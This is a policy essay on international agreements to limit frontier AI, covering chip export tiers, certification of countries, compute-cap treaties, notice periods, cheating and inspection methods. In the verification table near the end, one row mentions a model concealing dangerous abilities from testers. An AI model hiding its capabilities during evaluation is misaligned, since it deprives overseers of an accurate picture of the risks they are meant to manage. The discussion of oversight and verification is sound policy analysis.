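| Compute caps | Above one limit only a joint laboratory may train models, and above another nobody may | Frontier developers, and people who would have benefited from their models | Members apply pressure, and can relax the cap or leave |

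**The tiered chip rule** is the only one of the five that a government has adopted. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, in January 2025. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes got almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap on the computing power they could import. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under export control for the first time.

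The tiers in the US AI Diffusion Rule roughly followed alliances and the risk that a country would pass chips on. But they split the European Union, putting western members in the top tier and many eastern members in the middle one. The EU is a single market with one AI law, so the split can't have reflected differences in how members regulate AI. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Complaints from middle-tier countries show that a country will object more strongly to a cap on chip imports when its neighbour has none.

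**Certifying whole countries** would give governments a way to earn better treatment. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a new international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies if their AI oversight met a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation could require both bans for certification. Aviation has a similar system. American officials judge whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to the United States.

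An aeroplane is much easier to identify than a product that involves AI. Airbnb, for example, uses a customised Chinese model in its customer service. If China were uncertified, members would have to decide whether an American booking service counted as a Chinese AI product. A narrower ban on the models themselves would be easier to apply, though it would not stop people from downloading them.

The threat of a trade ban also works much better against small countries. To use invented numbers, if members buy $2 billion of affected goods a year from a small country and would pay 10 percent more for them elsewhere, a ban costs members $200 million a year. If they buy $500 billion a year from a large producer state, a ban at the same markup costs them $50 billion a year, and some members will look for a reason to certify that state anyway. Certification therefore works best for stopping a small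 country from becoming a haven for careless developers.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models a proposed **Secure Chips Agreement** on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. A new agency would check each country's rules on frontier AI, and members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. Belfield estimates that these are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so the limits would barely affect ordinary computing.

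A country could not escape the controls for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years at most. Belfield expects members to have little patience with "compute havens", the equivalent of tax havens, because these would undercut both their safety and their companies. Chinese companies have rented chips in Malaysia, so the checks would also have to cover a data centre's customers.

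Belfield lists three drawbacks of the agreement: it would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, it would divide the world into countries that are allowed to hold a dangerous technology and countries that are not, and China might see it as hostile. The first has become more serious since 2024. Belfield thought independent chip supply chains were years if not decades away, but DeepSeek is now preparing to train on Huawei's chips. Members lose leverage over a country once its own chips are good enough, even if they are still worse than Nvidia's.

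### Treaties and compute caps

The remaining two designs apply the same limits to every member. They still affect countries very differently, because only a few have developers large enough to reach those limits.

Under the conditional treaty that *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Whether it did so would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. One view is that developers should have to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti instead suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps novices make a bioweapon. Today's tests are better suited to the second approach, because they reveal dangers more reliably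 than they rule them out. But such a trial takes time, and the developer would presumably keep training until the results were available.

The same review compares the limits in other proposals, from the campaign group PauseAI and several groups of researchers. Most of these limits are far below current practice.

| Proposal | Oversight begins at | Only a joint international laboratory above | Total ban above |
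|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ operations | – | – |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | No figure | "Tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, it would have had to be trained in a joint laboratory, and anything much larger would have been illegal. At least three models have since passed 10²⁶. A government that signed such a treaty today would have to stop its companies from repeating training runs they have already done, and decide what to do about the resulting models.

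A fixed cap also becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained at Bilge's limit in five years would be as capable as one trained today with 32 times as much, or 8 × 10²⁶ operations. The cap would have to fall each year to keep capability constant. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a yearly meeting in Geneva to review it, and other researchers think every couple of months would be better. But more developers could reach a lower cap, so more of them would need monitoring. By contrast, Belfield expects a domestic threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

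### Hold-outs, exits and notice

Countries will be reluctant to accept limits on AI unless they know how they could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement to cap training compute, signed by China and every NATO member but not by some less capable countries. Signatories have no technical means of stopping one another's training, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

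Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead say how a single dissatisfied country may withdraw. The lack of such conditions matters more for AI because a permanent cap would also prevent people from getting the benefits of safe AI.

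Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely continue. A fixed period is easy to verify, but companies that expect the cap to expire could use the time to prepare for a burst of training. They would also have a strong incentive to influence the organisation's conditions for continuing development. An expert panel could judge the remaining risk instead, but a government may not agree to be bound by a panel that weighs unemployment or extinction differently from how it does.

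Countries could also leave the agreement early in extraordinary circumstances. Finke imagines a hold-out that was far behind but then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. With a longer period, the hold-out might finish building while the signatories were still bound. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

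The calculation assumes that signatories notice as soon as building begins. If they notice two months late, only two months remain before the data centre is ready. They would still have some slack, because the hold-out must then train its model and the signatories already have data centres. But a shorter notice period also makes it easier for a signatory to leave for bad reasons. Countries may also disagree about which reasons are good enough. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise this as legitimate.

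### Heavier duties for producer states

Climate law has a principle for sharing duties among unequal countries, called "common but differentiated responsibilities". Governments adopted it at the Rio summit in 1992. Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but those that contributed most to the problem and can best afford to act should do more. The case for applying it to frontier AI would go like this:

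1. Developers in a few countries create most of the catastrophic risk from frontier AI.
2. Those countries get a large share of the profits and power.
3. People elsewhere share the risk but had no say in creating it.
4. Producer states have the money and expertise to reduce it, and only they can inspect the laboratories.
5. Therefore producer states should accept stricter duties and help to pay for other countries' protection.

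I find no serious flaw in the fourth premise, and it would support the conclusion even without the others.

The third argument is also strong, because consent matters whenever someone imposes a danger on others. The first resembles the argument from past emissions, but only partly, because carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, whereas most old training runs do no further harm. Published weights are an exception, since nobody can recall them.

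**Giving some countries lighter duties may protect the next careless producer.** The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries. China had no binding limit and became the largest emitter about a decade later. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the country never ratified the protocol. An AI treaty that applied stricter duties only to a fixed list of producers would have the same weakness, and AI development could move faster than heavy industry did.

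The best approach is to attach duties to an activity instead of a list of countries. If a treaty covers every training run above a threshold, a country without such runs has almost nothing to do, and its duties begin when a developer arrives. Rich countries can still pay more of the cost. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked partly in this way. It gave developing countries money and ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, but they still had to phase them out. Ten years would be far too long to delay controls on a model that could help cause a pandemic, so for AI, countries' obligations should differ mostly in how much they pay.

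**Treaty requirements can favour the countries able to meet them.** If only a few countries have the inspectors and secure laboratories that a treaty requires, only they may be able to train frontier models legally, and their companies would face less competition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and other members have complained for decades that the five have not disarmed as they promised. Belfield expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a similar hierarchy in AI.

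Belfield's agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power. This is a fair bargain if dependent states can rely on it. After June 2026, they have good reason to want more than a promise, such as computing capacity in their own territory or a contract that sets out when a supplier may cut them off. Neither would fully protect them, because an American company must obey American law wherever its servers are.

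### The objection from cheating

Some sceptics think any agreement would restrain only honest countries, and they have a good precedent. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspection system. The START treaty on nuclear weapons, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites, had a much better record.

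A little cheating would not necessarily ruin an agreement on AI. A secret project has to stay small enough to hide, so it will usually be slower than an open one. Suppose that a rival cheats at full speed anyway while the leader obeys the cap. The leader stays ahead if

d + n < L,

where d is the time it takes to discover the cheating, n is the notice period and L is the leader's lead. With a lead of seven months and a notice period of four, inspectors have three months to find out. General treaty law may let a country suspend an agreement sooner after a serious breach, which would give them longer.

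But a cap tends to eliminate the lead. Once the rival has legally reached the same limit, L is close to zero, and any undetected cheating puts the rival ahead. Cheating therefore becomes a greater risk to the leader later in the agreement, unless inspections improve. This is a better reason for American caution than the claim that China can't be trusted, and it also applies to Chinese officials if they expect to catch up.

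### What inspectors can check

| Question | What outsiders can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone building a very large data centre? | Construction, power supply and cooling | Work split among smaller sites |
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, and the chips themselves during inspections | Smuggled chips, and chips from makers outside the system |
| What are the chips computing? | Logs and samples, if the operator cooperates | A disguised training run, or false logs |
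| Is the model dangerous? | Dangerous abilities that testers manage to bring out | Abilities that testers miss or the model conceals |
| Has someone improved an existing model? | Very little without access to the company | Later training and better software around the model |

Inspectors can enforce rules about large buildings and new chips much more easily than rules about a model's capabilities, which matter most for safety.

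Belfield suggested better tools in 2024, starting with a register in which six companies, including Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC, would record who owned each advanced chip. Later chips could help to prove where they were. An inspector would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

distance ≤ 150 × t kilometres,

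where t is the reply time in milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may simply be busy. The method also can't reveal who is using the chip, so a company in Beijing could rent one in Malaysia without affecting the result.

Belfield also describes chips that would stop working without regular permission, or that would begin a large training run only if several governments approved it. Such chips would make cheating far harder, but each country would give its rivals a veto over part of its economy. In July 2026, Finke still treated this kind of enforcement as something to hope for and planned for a world without it. A treaty signed now would have to rely mostly on inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and records from chip companies.

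### A coalition without China

Other sceptics accept that allies could keep an agreement among themselves but doubt that it would contain a risk everyone shares. The history of encryption supports this doubt. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Open-weight models are just as easy to copy, so a coalition that kept its own models from outsiders could not have stopped anyone from downloading Kimi K3.

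The objection is weaker for accidents in the laboratory, because the United States hosts most of the world's frontier computing. If the members of an American-led coalition made their own developers contain their models properly, they would reduce the risk from most of the world's frontier development, whatever China did. Without the United States, which these proposals usually cast as the leader, a coalition would cover very little of that development.

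A coalition can also leave room for China to join. Belfield points out that export controls cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would let it buy them again if it passed the checks. That offer is worth most while Chinese developers still need foreign chips. Moonshot's search for computing power in Indonesia and Europe suggests that some still do.
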